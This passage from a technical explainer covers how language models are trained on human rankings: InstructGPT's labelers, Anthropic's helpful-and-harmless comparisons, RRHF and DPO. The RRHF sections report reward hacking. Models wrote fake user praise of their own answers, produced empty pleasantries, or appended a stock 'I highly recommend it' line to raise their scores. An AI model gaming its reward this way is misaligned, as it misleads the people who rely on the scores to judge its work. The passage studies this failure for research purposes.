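Some faults probably came from the labelers' instructions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, InstructGPT began by stating that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that the reward model learned to score hedging highly in general. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Few training prompts contained such premises, so labelers had had little opportunity to rank a correction above an answer that accepted the premise.

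### Whose preferences

Labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers did in the summarization project, although the new prompts covered far more kinds of task.

To test whether the reward model had only learned the preferences of particular labelers, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and the choices of the held-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%. The first figure is close to the rate at which two labelers agree, so the models probably had little left to learn about the average labeler. The small drop for the held-out group suggests that the models learned only a little that was specific to individuals.

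A second group of labelers, who had contributed no training data and had not been screened, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. But they came from the same two contracting companies. Neither test covers people who differ from the labelers more than the labelers differ from one another.

The labelers were unrepresentative of the public. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The labelers followed instructions written by the researchers, who also settled difficult cases in the chat room and had selected labelers partly for agreeing with them. OpenAI's customers influenced the models too, by supplying most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the customers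 were skewed toward those employees' networks.

OpenAI also changed its instructions to labelers between training and evaluation. While collecting training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what it really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from rankings made under different priorities than those used in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm.

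To save money, usually only one labeler ranked the responses to a given prompt, so the data rarely shows where a second labeler would have disagreed. Disagreement across similar prompts can still affect the reward model, but only by narrowing the gap between scores. If 60% of labelers prefer a formal tone and 40% a casual one, the formal response scores about 0.4 points higher.

PPO then trains the model to earn higher scores. Under Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.02 and no pretraining term, a reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the formal response over the casual one by hundreds of millions. Real training stops far short of this optimum but moves toward it, so a modest majority preference among labelers can produce a nearly uniform style in the model.

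Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that their labelers, researchers or customers are the right people to decide how a model behaves. They suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. They note that no single model can satisfy everyone.

### ChatGPT and the models OpenAI sold

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI noted in a footnote to its announcement that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data with "a similar but slightly different training method". It later disclosed that it had trained one of the InstructGPT models on the API, text-davinci-002, with supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses and on model responses that labelers had graded 7 out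 of 7. This model, a leading commercial model of 2022, therefore learned from the labelers' grades without directly using their rankings. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO.

ChatGPT followed at the end of the year. According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT was trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. For the SFT stage, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. For the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then ran PPO and repeated the process several times. OpenAI described the comparison data only as "two or more" ranked responses, so the typical length of a ranking is unknown.

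OpenAI said that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Labelers in the summarization project two years earlier had also preferred longer summaries.

### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons

Anthropic used a similar method but collected its judgments in pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each turn the model offered two responses, the crowdworker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

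Pairs suited Anthropic's setting better than OpenAI's. Longer lists save the most effort when labelers first have to read a prompt someone else wrote. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, so longer lists would have saved them less effort, and reading nine responses at every turn would have made the conversation very slow.

The result was the helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset. Each record contains a prompt (the conversation so far), two responses, and a label for the better one. Crowdworkers could also indicate how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data contains neither ties nor degrees of preference.

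Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. In the helpfulness conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response, so the other response counts as the better one in the dataset. The separation mattered because responses often rank in opposite orders on the two criteria. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

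Because each conversation used to collect harmlessness data continued from the more harmful response, it drifted toward worse behavior. The "better" response in a pair was often just the less bad of the two, and after the first turn the data rarely contained a skillful reply to a harmful request. One early group of models learned to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that models could learn from the data what to avoid but not what to do instead. They recommended that other researchers have people choose the better response in these conversations too.

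Anthropic collected the comparisons in three rounds, with better models each time:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n with an early reward model, usually n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Comparisons from the later rounds were harder to judge but more useful for training. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 74% of held-out pairs from the first round, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. In a controlled experiment on helpfulness, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another using the same number drawn equally from all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The datasets were the same size, so the improvement came from which responses people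 had compared. Changing which responses people compare can therefore make their judgments more useful without asking for longer rankings.

The labels were noisier than OpenAI's. Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by how well they judged responses. Its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. They measured this on about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were harder than average, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

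Anthropic's training was simpler than OpenAI's in other respects. It had no SFT stage on human-written responses, and its KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Anthropic used the same process for *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained a helpful model on human comparisons and then replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback.

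Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and the harmlessness comparisons later. OpenAI kept its InstructGPT rankings private, so many researchers who wanted to improve on PPO tested their methods on HH. Each HH record has only two responses (K = 2), so to train on longer rankings, they had to generate extra responses and rank them another way, usually with a reward model.

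## RRHF: ranking responses by the model's own probabilities

By early 2023, researchers outside OpenAI had public comparison data and open models to train, but PPO was still hard to run. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, complained that PPO has many settings to tune and that its standard implementation keeps four models in memory. They replaced it with RRHF ("Rank Responses to align Human Feedback"), which trains a single model on ranked responses, much as SFT trains it on good ones.

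### Doing without the other three models

RRHF learns from lists of responses to the same prompt, with a reward for each response. The responses can come from the model itself, from a stronger model such as ChatGPT, or from a person, and bad ones are useful too. PPO, by contrast, learns only from responses that the policy has recently generated.

In the standard version of RRHF, researchers generate all the responses before training and score each once, so the reward model doesn't have to stay in memory. RRHF also replaces the value model with comparisons among the responses in a list, an idea that GRPO later brought into reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues left out the reference model too, arguing that a KL penalty is unnecessary when the training responses come from the model's starting version rather than from a policy that keeps changing.

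RRHF adds only 30 lines of code to an SFT program. On eight A100 GPUs, generating the responses took four to six hours, and training took about as long. But RRHF uses more memory per prompt than PPO because the policy has to process all the responses in a list together.

### Penalizing only the pairs in the wrong order

RRHF gives each response a score p, which is the policy's mean log-probability. It then compares the order of these scores with the order of the rewards, using the loss

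L_rank = Σ max(0, p(worse) − p(better))

The sum runs over all pairs in the list. A pair contributes nothing if the better response already has the higher score. Otherwise it contributes the difference between the two scores. Researchers call this shape a hinge loss. For the four Moon responses, which the judge ranked A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, the six terms are:

| Pair | p(better) | p(worse) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
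| A ≻ B | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| A ≻ C | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| A ≻ D | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| B ≻ C | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| B ≻ D | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0 |
| C ≻ D | −1.5 | −1.1 | 0.4 |

The total is 0.7. Each wrongly ordered pair pushes its better response up and its worse response down with a strength of 1, so the net push is +2 on A, −1 on B, +1 on C and −2 on D. B is the second-best response, but it goes down because the policy gives it a higher probability than A. C ranks third but goes up because the policy gives it a much lower probability than the false response D.

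These strengths don't depend on how wrong the order is, so a pair that is off by 0.01 is corrected as strongly as one that is off by 0.4. They don't depend on the gap between the rewards either. Yuan and colleagues considered this an advantage over PPO because comparisons are easier to learn than absolute values. When all six pairs are in the right order, the ranking loss is zero, even if A leads B by almost nothing, whereas a Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening the gap.

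RRHF's loss is pairwise, but it uses every pair in the ranking. It can also reach zero just by making bad responses less probable, without making any good response more probable. Yuan and colleagues therefore added an SFT term for the response with the highest reward:

L = L_rank − log π(y_best | x)

As printed, the SFT term is a sum over tokens, while the scores in the ranking loss are averages, so the SFT term dominates. If response A has 40 tokens, its SFT term is 48 and the ranking loss is 0.7. The SFT term pushes up each of A's tokens with a strength of 1, and the ranking loss adds only 0.05. Most fine-tuning code instead averages the SFT loss over tokens, which would reduce the SFT push on each token to 0.025, half the push from the ranking loss.

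### A loss from summarization research

The ranking loss came from *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a method for summarizing news articles. The researchers generated several summaries of each article with a model called BART and picked out the best and the worst using ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary. BART gave the best summary a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time, hardly more often than chance. The researchers attributed this to training BART only on the human-written summaries.

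BRIO trains the model on its own summaries, ranked by ROUGE, with a hinge loss on their length-adjusted log-probabilities. After training, the model gave the better of two summaries a higher probability 79.6% of the time, up from 54.8%. The summaries it wrote also improved, from 44.3 to 47.8 on ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words.

Training on ranked outputs also removed a fault the model had learned by imitation. Some human-written summaries contained the phrase "click here", left over from web links, and BART reproduced it in 96 test summaries. After BRIO training the phrase never appeared, probably because summaries containing it rarely scored well.

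Yuan and colleagues changed three things. They ranked responses with a reward model instead of ROUGE, so they didn't need a human-written response to every prompt. They also dropped BRIO's margin, a minimum lead the better response must have. The margin is λ for neighbors in the ranking, 2λ for responses two places apart, and so on. With λ = 0.1, the ranking loss for the Moon responses would be 1.3 instead of 0.7. B and D would contribute 0.1 even though they are in the right order, because B leads by 0.1 and the margin requires 0.2. Yuan and colleagues got good results without a margin and didn't want another setting to tune.

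The third change was to give the ranking loss and the SFT term equal weight. BRIO worked best when the ranking loss had a weight of 100, but in preliminary experiments with RRHF, weights of 10 and 100 gave worse results than 1. The two papers' weights are hard to compare because their effect depends on response length and on whether the code sums or averages over tokens. BRIO shows that the SFT term is necessary, since a model trained with the ranking loss alone could choose among another model's summaries but could no longer write its own.

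### Results on Anthropic's comparisons

For the main experiments, Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH dataset and three models, each with 7 billion parameters. LLaMA was a plain language model from Meta, Alpaca was a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and Alpaca-sft was Alpaca after further fine-tuning on the preferred HH responses. For each prompt they generated four responses, usually with diverse beam search, which builds several responses side by side and penalizes similarity between them. They added the dataset's own two responses, so each prompt had K = 6 responses and 15 pairs.

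A public reward model, trained on HH, scored all six responses. *Wombat* (GanjinZero, 2023), the page for the released code, notes that these included the two that people had already compared. The human labels therefore affected RRHF only through the reward model, which agreed with them on 68.5% of test pairs, so on some prompts RRHF probably trained the model to prefer the response that people had rejected.

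The same reward model scored the results, and higher scores are better. For comparison, the dataset's preferred responses averaged −1.24 and its rejected responses averaged −1.48.

| Training | LLaMA | Alpaca | Alpaca-sft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.89 | −1.18 | −1.46 |
| PPO | −1.62 | −1.03 | −1.25 |
| RRHF | −1.34 | −1.03 | −1.19 |

RRHF matched PPO on Alpaca and beat it on the other two models. Three runs on Alpaca gave −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. RRHF reached −0.96 with top-p sampling, which draws tokens at random, instead of diverse beam search. PPO also used top-p sampling. Best-of-4 scored about the same, −0.97, by generating four responses from the original Alpaca and keeping the best. It has to do this every time someone uses the model, while a model trained with RRHF generates only one response.

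Besides gaining a large advantage on LLaMA, RRHF raised the perplexity of the model's responses from 21 to 67, compared with 43 for PPO. Perplexity is higher for text to which another language model, here GPT-2, assigns a low probability, and a sharp rise often means less natural writing. Switching to ordinary beam search avoided this rise, giving a perplexity of 17 and a reward of −1.27.

With more tuning, PPO might have scored better in these comparisons. Yuan and colleagues describe it as sensitive to its settings, but they took those settings from a public example for a different model with 6 billion parameters.

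Human judges also found RRHF and PPO about equal. In 100 comparisons on Alpaca, they preferred RRHF 27 times and PPO 25 times, and called 48 ties. With only 52 decided cases, RRHF's true share of wins could be from about 39% to 65%. RRHF had 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses against the dataset's preferred responses. On 30 pairs that all the judges saw, two judges gave the same verdict 57.7% of the time, but picked opposite winners only 15.6% of the time.

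To test whether the ranking loss was necessary, Yuan and colleagues removed it and trained Alpaca only on the best response in each list. With ordinary beam search, the average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Before this training, Alpaca scored −1.18, so the ranking loss accounted for nearly three-quarters of the improvement. They didn't test a version that only compared the best response with each of the other five, so the experiment can't show whether the other 10 of the 15 pairs helped.

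The researchers also tested how well each model's mean log-probabilities predicted human choices on HH:

| Model | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| The reward model | 68.49% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca | 45.13% |
| LLaMA | 45.09% |

The untrained models ordered responses less accurately than chance. RRHF improved Alpaca's ordering a lot, but Alpaca was still less accurate than the reward model that supplied the rankings. PPO hardly changed the ordering, yet its responses scored as well as RRHF's. A model can therefore learn to write better responses without learning to rank the ones it is given, so ranking accuracy alone is a poor measure of such training.

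A few months later, *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023), which introduced PRO, retested RRHF on HH as one of its baselines.

### A best-of-n learner

Yuan and colleagues repeated the training with different sets of responses and found that the average reward of a trained model's responses was close to the average reward of the best response in each training list.

| Starting model | Responses ranked | Average of all | Average of the best | Trained model |
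|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4 of its own + 2 from HH | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca-sft | 4 of its own + 2 from HH | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | 4 of its own + 2 from HH | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca | 4 of its own | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca | 2 from HH | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |

The RRHF paper concludes that the method is a "best-of-n learner", meaning that it trains the model to produce, on the first attempt, a response about as good as the best of several. The SFT term raises the probability of the best response in each list, and the ranking loss lowers the probability of competing responses. A model trained only with SFT on the best responses scored −1.14, well below the −1.00 average of those responses.

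According to this account, the quality of the training responses limits what RRHF can achieve. LLaMA did worse than Alpaca when each trained on its own responses. All three starting models reached −1.31 when trained on only the two HH responses, so LLaMA had done worse because of its samples, not because it was less able to learn. Anthropic had likewise found that comparisons of better responses made better training data.

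The experiments give weaker evidence on whether longer rankings help. Alpaca's score rose from −1.31 with two responses to −1.08 with four and −1.02 with six, but each change in length also changed which responses were in the list. The best response in a longer list is usually better, and the gain may come from that response alone.

One way to raise the limit is to repeat the process. Yuan and colleagues generated new responses with the trained Alpaca, scored them and trained again. Human judges preferred the second-round model in 10 of 100 comparisons and called the other 90 ties. The second round raised the model's average reward from −1.02 to −0.96, and a third raised it to −0.94. The reward of the best training responses rose much faster, from −0.95 to −0.77 and then −0.65, so the trained model no longer came close to them.

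Part of the gap arose because the models had learned to exploit the reward model. They continued the conversation past their own response, writing a question from the user about whether the response was harmless and helpful, followed by an enthusiastic yes. The reward model scored this invented praise highly. The researchers cut off such text when testing the models but left it in the training responses, where it could raise the rewards.

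### Friendly, empty responses

Reward hacking became much worse when Yuan and colleagues generated responses during training, as PPO does. They updated the model that generated the responses every 32 training steps and added no KL penalty. The average reward rose quickly to 0.34, far above the −0.97 of best-of-4, but the responses became friendly and meaningless, such as "That sounds great! I appreciate your help. Thanks for your help!" Their perplexity was 64, compared with about 15 for the standard version of RRHF.

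Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, with a weight of 0.01, fixed the problem. Perplexity fell to 20, and the average reward was −0.86, better than both PPO and standard RRHF. However, no human judges compared these responses with the others, so the only evidence for this improvement comes from the reward model that the earlier run had exploited. The fix also brought back much of what RRHF was meant to avoid. The reference model had to be kept in memory again, the reward model had to score responses during training, and the penalty's weight had to be tuned. Training with online sampling took about 30 hours instead of four to six. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that this was "contrary to our original intention".

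Perplexity doesn't always reveal this kind of failure. In a smaller experiment, the team trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews. The reward model was a program that detects positive sentiment. Online sampling without a KL penalty raised the reward from 0.54 to 0.99 out of 1, while perplexity stayed at 32, the same as for standard RRHF. The model had learned to add "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone" to one review after another, which kept perplexity low because the sentence is fluent.

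Standard RRHF avoids most of this because its training responses don't change. Exact best-of-4 sampling can make a response at most four times as probable, since the response has only four chances to appear. If the starting model almost never writes empty pleasantries, they will seldom be in the lists, however highly the reward model would score them. But each new round of sampling from the updated model multiplies the limit by four, to 64 after three rounds and about a million after ten. An online run as long as the standard ones, about 3,600 steps, would update the sampling model more than a hundred times. RRHF only approximates best-of-n, so these figures are not strict limits for it, but they show how quickly repeated sampling loosens the limit.

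RRHF can therefore do without the reference model only when the responses are sampled in advance. It does save computing resources in that setting, and Yuan and colleagues recommend it mainly to people with limited resources. The starting model still restrains the policy through the responses it contributes to the lists, but once the policy supplies its own responses, it needs another restraint. RRHF also still needs a reward model to rank the responses, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey of DPO. Later methods for longer rankings, such as RCPO (Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*) and f-RPO (Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*), put the reference model back into the loss.

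### Rankings by ChatGPT

Yuan and colleagues also used RRHF to train a general chatbot, Wombat. For each of Alpaca's 52,000 training prompts, they collected five responses, two from ChatGPT and one each from text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT then graded every response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of the four grades was the reward. RRHF does not rank responses with equal rewards against each other.

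On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 616 to Alpaca's 567. It also beat a version of LLaMA trained with SFT on ChatGPT's responses, by 612 to 574. This suggests that Wombat learned something from the rankings that it would not have learned by imitating ChatGPT. But Wombat started from Alpaca, so it also had an extra stage of training. ChatGPT beat Wombat by 669 to 548, and the researchers attributed most of this gap to Wombat's weaker reasoning.

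### When the ranking is wrong

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) compared RRHF with DPO, which trains on pairs and measures each response's probability relative to a reference model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on math problems that it had solved in all eight attempts. Since all eight solutions were correct, they ranked them by other signs of quality. Their version of RRHF used the whole ranking and gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in quality, while DPO used only the best and worst solutions.

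On long chains of additions and subtractions, RRHF did much better. When the researchers ranked solutions by how certain the model had been of each token, RRHF raised accuracy from 10.6% to 29.3%, and DPO raised it to 16.3%. On GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, the result reversed. The model started at 67.8%, and DPO came out ahead under every way of ranking the solutions:

| Basis of the ranking | DPO | RRHF variant |
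|---|---|---|
| Judgments by a larger model, Qwen3-30B | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| The model's certainty about its tokens | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Chance | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| Judgments by the model itself | 69.3% | 55.4% |

The small model ranked its own solutions to these word problems poorly. Its rankings had a slight negative correlation (−0.2) with the larger model's, and training on them with RRHF lowered the score by more than 12 percentage points.

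Hiss and colleagues suggest two reasons for RRHF's weaker results. DPO limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, whereas RRHF has only its SFT term to do this. RRHF also fits the order of all eight solutions, so a ranking with systematic errors gives it more wrong comparisons to learn from. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't separate their effects.

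## DPO: training on pairs without a reward model

RRHF removed reinforcement learning but still needed a reward model to rank the responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and keeps the KL penalty that RRHF dropped. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method from the same objective as RLHF. Its loss on preference pairs has almost the same form as the loss for training a reward model.

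### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

In RLHF, the policy π should maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

over its own responses. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization problem, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β = log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Its actual sum is Z(x), the partition function, and dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

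π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now the average of log (π(y | x) / π*(y | x)), minus log Z(x). The average is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is π*. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same formula in 2019, without writing out the constant.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving for the reward:

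r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. The probability that a judge prefers one response to another then depends only on π* and the reference model. Replacing π* with the policy in training, and making the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

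L = −log σ(β log (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This is the reward model's loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l, with β log (π / π_ref) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward and prove that it can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

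In the Moon example, suppose responses A and D have 40 tokens each. DPO uses total log-probabilities, not means, so A starts at −48 and D at −44. If training moves A to −43 and D to −49, then with β = 0.1 their implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss for the pair is 0.31. The loss would be the same if A had fallen to −53 and D to −59, because it depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the preferred response less probable.

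Each pair pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, with a strength of β times one minus the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the judge's choice. The push weakens as the winner's implicit reward rises further above the loser's, but it never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

DPO training uses two models, the policy and the reference model, while PPO uses four. The policy doesn't have to generate text during training. The reference model should resemble the source of the responses. If that source isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

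### The version for whole rankings

The paper's appendix extends DPO to rankings of any length by putting the implicit reward r̂ into the Plackett-Luce model. For responses numbered from best to worst,

L = −Σ log [exp r̂(x, y_k) / (exp r̂(x, y_k) + … + exp r̂(x, y_K))]

where the sum runs over the places k = 1 to K. The partition function cancels here too. Writing out the full rewards would multiply the top of each fraction and every term at the bottom by the same factor, exp(β log Z(x)).

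Rafailov and colleagues didn't test this version, though one of their experiments had suitable data. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 movie-review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and formed six pairs from each set of four. LiPO, RCPO and f-RPO later tested losses for whole rankings.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. Each pair then has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and a ranking of four responses has a loss of ln 24 ≈ 3.18, because equal rewards make all 24 orders equally likely. These values are the same whether the reference model orders the responses perfectly or backwards. RRHF's ranking loss would instead start at zero if the model already ordered the responses correctly.

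The table shows the total push on each Moon response in the first update. The RRHF column leaves out RRHF's SFT term, and the DPO columns are in multiples of β. The methods use different scales, so only the pattern within each column is comparable.

| Response | Judge's place | Policy's place | RRHF | DPO, all six pairs | DPO, Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | +2 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
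| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.42 |
| C | 3 | 4 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| D | 4 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.08 |

RRHF pushes B down, while both forms of DPO push it up because it beats two of the three other responses. The Plackett-Luce form hardly moves C and moves D the most, pushing it down because it loses all three choices.

### Early results against PPO

On the movie-review task, the classifier's score served as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

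Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts using OpenAI's comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither method used for training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

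The evidence from dialogue is weaker because there was no good PPO model to compare DPO with. The researchers tried a public one but couldn't find a prompt or sampling setting that made it better than plain Pythia-2.8B, the model their DPO training started from. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well. DPO also improved on the preferred responses in Anthropic's HH data.

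### Why open recipes settled on pairs

DPO spread quickly. Hugging Face used it for Zephyr in 2023. Meta had trained the Llama 2 chat models with RLHF, but used DPO for Llama 3 in 2024. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) says DPO is popular because it needs less compute.

The available data also suited pairwise training. HH and OpenAI's Reddit comparisons have only two responses per prompt, so the Plackett-Luce loss would have added nothing. UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged responses from other models, has four per prompt, but Zephyr was trained on a "binarized" version that keeps two of them and so only one of the six pairs.

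Pairs were also the easiest format to use. Rafailov and colleagues published short code for the pairwise loss but none for the Plackett-Luce loss. Their code lets a response appear in several pairs, so a developer could have trained on all six pairs from a ranking of four while running each response through the policy only once. Most later work instead treated a preference record as one winner and one loser, the definition Liu and colleagues use in their survey of DPO. They also describe SLiC-HF, a method from the same period that trains on pairs using a margin-based hinge loss and no reference model.

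Pairs became the default because they were cheap and convenient. None of these early projects compared DPO on pairs with DPO on full rankings.

### Models that misorder their own training data

Chen and colleagues asked whether preference training teaches a model to give better responses higher probabilities. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Implicit reward accuracy instead counts a pair as correct if the preferred response has gained more probability than the other, relative to the reference model.

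The paper's tables cover 14 open models, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models such as Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma, Tulu 2 and Zephyr. The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. Most accuracies were below 60%, including those of models trained on preferences. The table compares two models before and after DPO, using mean log-probabilities.

| Dataset | Chance | Zephyr, SFT only | Zephyr after DPO | Tulu 2, SFT only | Tulu 2 after DPO |
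|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, test set | 50% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, without ties | 50% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 50% | 43.9% | 42.5% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 50% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| UltraFeedback, exact order of four | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

With 1,000 examples, differences of one or two points mean little, so DPO had almost no visible effect on these accuracies. Scores were low on every dataset except the synthetic one, where even GPT-2 scored 81.5%. On UltraFeedback, no model put all four responses in the right order more than 3.5% of the time, less often than random guessing would. Zephyr was trained on only one pair from each set of four, so its training provided little information about the full order.

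Total log-probabilities gave lower scores, around 46% on HH, because they put longer responses, which people often prefer, at a disadvantage.

### What perfect training would achieve

Perfect training wouldn't necessarily put every pair in order, because the KL penalty holds the policy near the reference model. If a share α of judges prefers y_w, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy for both DPO and RLHF satisfies

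π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

Training shifts the difference between the pair's log-probabilities by the reward gap divided by β. Suppose B has 15 tokens and C has 60, so the reference model gives B a log-probability of −15 and C −90. The table shows the three Moon pairs that the reference model misorders, with β = 0.1.

| Pair | Worse response's lead in log-probability | Shift under perfect training | DPO loss at which the order flips |
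|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ D | 4 | 30 | 0.51 |
| A ≻ B | 33 | 10 | 0.036 |
| C ≻ D | 46 | 15 | 0.010 |

Only the first pair flips, so the best possible policy orders four of the six pairs correctly. It still gives B a far higher probability than A, mainly because B is much shorter. With β = 0.01 the shifts would be ten times as large and all three pairs would flip.

Chen and colleagues calculated this idealized accuracy on AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair. They didn't know every model's β, so they tried five values. For Zephyr, the median idealized accuracy was 99% by total log-probability, and its actual accuracy was 42%. By mean log-probability, the figures were 98% and 54%.

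These idealized figures are probably too high. Chen and colleagues treated a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, but if 85% of people prefer a response, the true odds are less than 6 to 1, and four judges will still all choose it about half the time.

A newer estimate is much lower. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that even the best policy under the KL penalty would misorder 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses typically differed by dozens, while the reward shifted that difference by only 0.20 on average. That shift implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which Bradley-Terry judges would choose the better response 50.5% of the time. Real judges agree more often than that, so this estimate probably errs in the other direction.

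Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have "fundamentally different objectives" when the reference model is badly wrong about a pair. Chen and colleagues' formula shows that the two methods share an optimum if the data contains the true proportion of judges who prefer each response. But when each pair has only one label, DPO treats the winner as certain to win and can always lower its loss by widening the gap between winner and loser. The disagreement is therefore more about limited data than about the derivation. Either way, the outcome depends on both the reference model and the judgments. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) studies DPO as a voting rule with this property.

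### Why the order rarely flips

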